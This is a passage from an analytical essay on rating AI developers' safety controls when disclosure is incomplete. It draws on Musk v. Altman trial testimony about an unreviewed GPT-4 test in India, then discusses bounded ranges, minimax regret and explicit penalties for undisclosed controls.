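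The GPT-4 test in India, which Keach Hagey reported in 2025, was an exception. In May 2026, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified in *Musk v. Altman* that Microsoft had run the test through its Bing search engine before the board evaluated the model, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell didn't consider that model very dangerous, but thought the company needed reliable procedures before the technology became more powerful.

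Fortune (2023) reported in February of that year that users in India seemed to have come across Bing's chatbot months before its strange behaviour made headlines elsewhere. That report was evidence of the test, but not of the missing approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account, adds that Altman had not told OpenAI's board about the test. The trial testimony therefore confirmed under oath something already in the press. Hagey relied on insiders, and the testimony may draw on the same people's knowledge, so the two shouldn't automatically count as independent sources.

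Even an explicit denial can be wrong. According to Madhyamam Online, Microsoft at first denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4, then later confirmed that they had. A map that treated the denial as conclusive would have had a narrower range and a false entry.

Other evidence from the trial supports more limited changes to the map. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. She testified that she did not believe this was true. Her testimony is evidence of a false claim about an exemption, but it doesn't by itself establish that the model was released without a review. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without one. Piedmont Exedra explained that an expert witness commented on that claim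 only on the assumption that the lawyer would prove it, so an analyst should record it as an allegation.

To use such a check properly, the mapmaker needs a dated list of all the old blanks, including those that later records don't fill. Picking out the India test afterwards shows that a map can miss an exception, but not how often this happens.

Lawyers also select what a trial reveals. Musk's side used testimony from Murati and other former insiders to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) noted that nobody in that week's hearings had yet mentioned the racist posts and sexual images that Musk's chatbot, Grok, had produced. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the trial exposed OpenAI president Greg Brockman's private journal, text messages and emails, but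 the judge dismissed Musk's claims. A map should present the testimony as sworn statements rather than court findings.

Bounds can show how little a selective release settles. Suppose an old map had 20 blanks, and court records later show that four of those controls were absent and one was present. The other 15 remain unknown, so the number absent could be anywhere from 4 to 19, or 20% to 95%. The 80% absence rate among the five resolved blanks should therefore not be taken as the rate for all 20.

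### Do wide ranges protect secretive companies?

Developer C has disclosed only two of the ten facts, yet the top of its range is 9, higher than A's. Its press office could truthfully say that independent analysts had not ruled out nine controls. A score of 1 out of 10 would put far more pressure on C. Critics can fairly complain that a mapmaker who refuses to rank C lets it avoid judgement by withholding information.

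Statisticians have long worried that cautious ranges are too wide to use. In 1954 William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a conservative way to allow for people who don't answer surveys. Cochran later concluded that the resulting margins of error were too large to be useful. Manski replies to such complaints that researchers with wide ranges should accept weaker conclusions than they would like. That is the right rule for a map's claims about C's controls, but it doesn't address the complaint about pressure.

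One answer is to report the width of the range as a finding about disclosure. In C's summary, the analyst would write that the company has between one and nine controls and has not disclosed whether it has eight of them. C can't dismiss this criticism as guesswork, and it fits the separate disclosure scores suggested for governance grades. The analyst should count a control as undisclosed only if someone has searched for it, because C isn't responsible for unfinished research.

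Readers can also make choices when the ranges are wide. Manski recommends considering *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best alternative is smallest. Suppose a customer wants the developer with the most controls. Choosing A could leave the customer at most four controls short, if A has six and B has ten. The shortfall could be as large as five with B and nine with C. Under this rule, the customer should choose A, even though the bounds don't prove that A has the most controls. C's secrecy counts against it here, even though the customer doesn't assume that its unknown controls are absent.

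The critics' argument about incentives is stronger. If C admits that one of its unknown controls is absent, its range falls from 1–9 to 1–8, which makes it look worse. When unknowns count as zero, the same admission doesn't change its score. Ranges alone can therefore discourage a poorly governed company from disclosing its gaps.

An explicit penalty can correct this. Suppose an index deducts half a point for each undisclosed control and shows the deduction in its own column. A would lose 1 point, B 3 and C 4. C could reduce its penalty to 3.5 by admitting a gap, so it would have some reason to be honest. Unlike scoring every unknown as zero, this keeps the penalty separate from any claim about the company's practices.

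The size of the deduction is a policy choice, and the index should explain it. The index should also waive the deduction where the law keeps a record confidential or where publishing a detail would help an attacker. Even with the waiver, the control would still be unknown, and the range for the company's practices would be just as wide.
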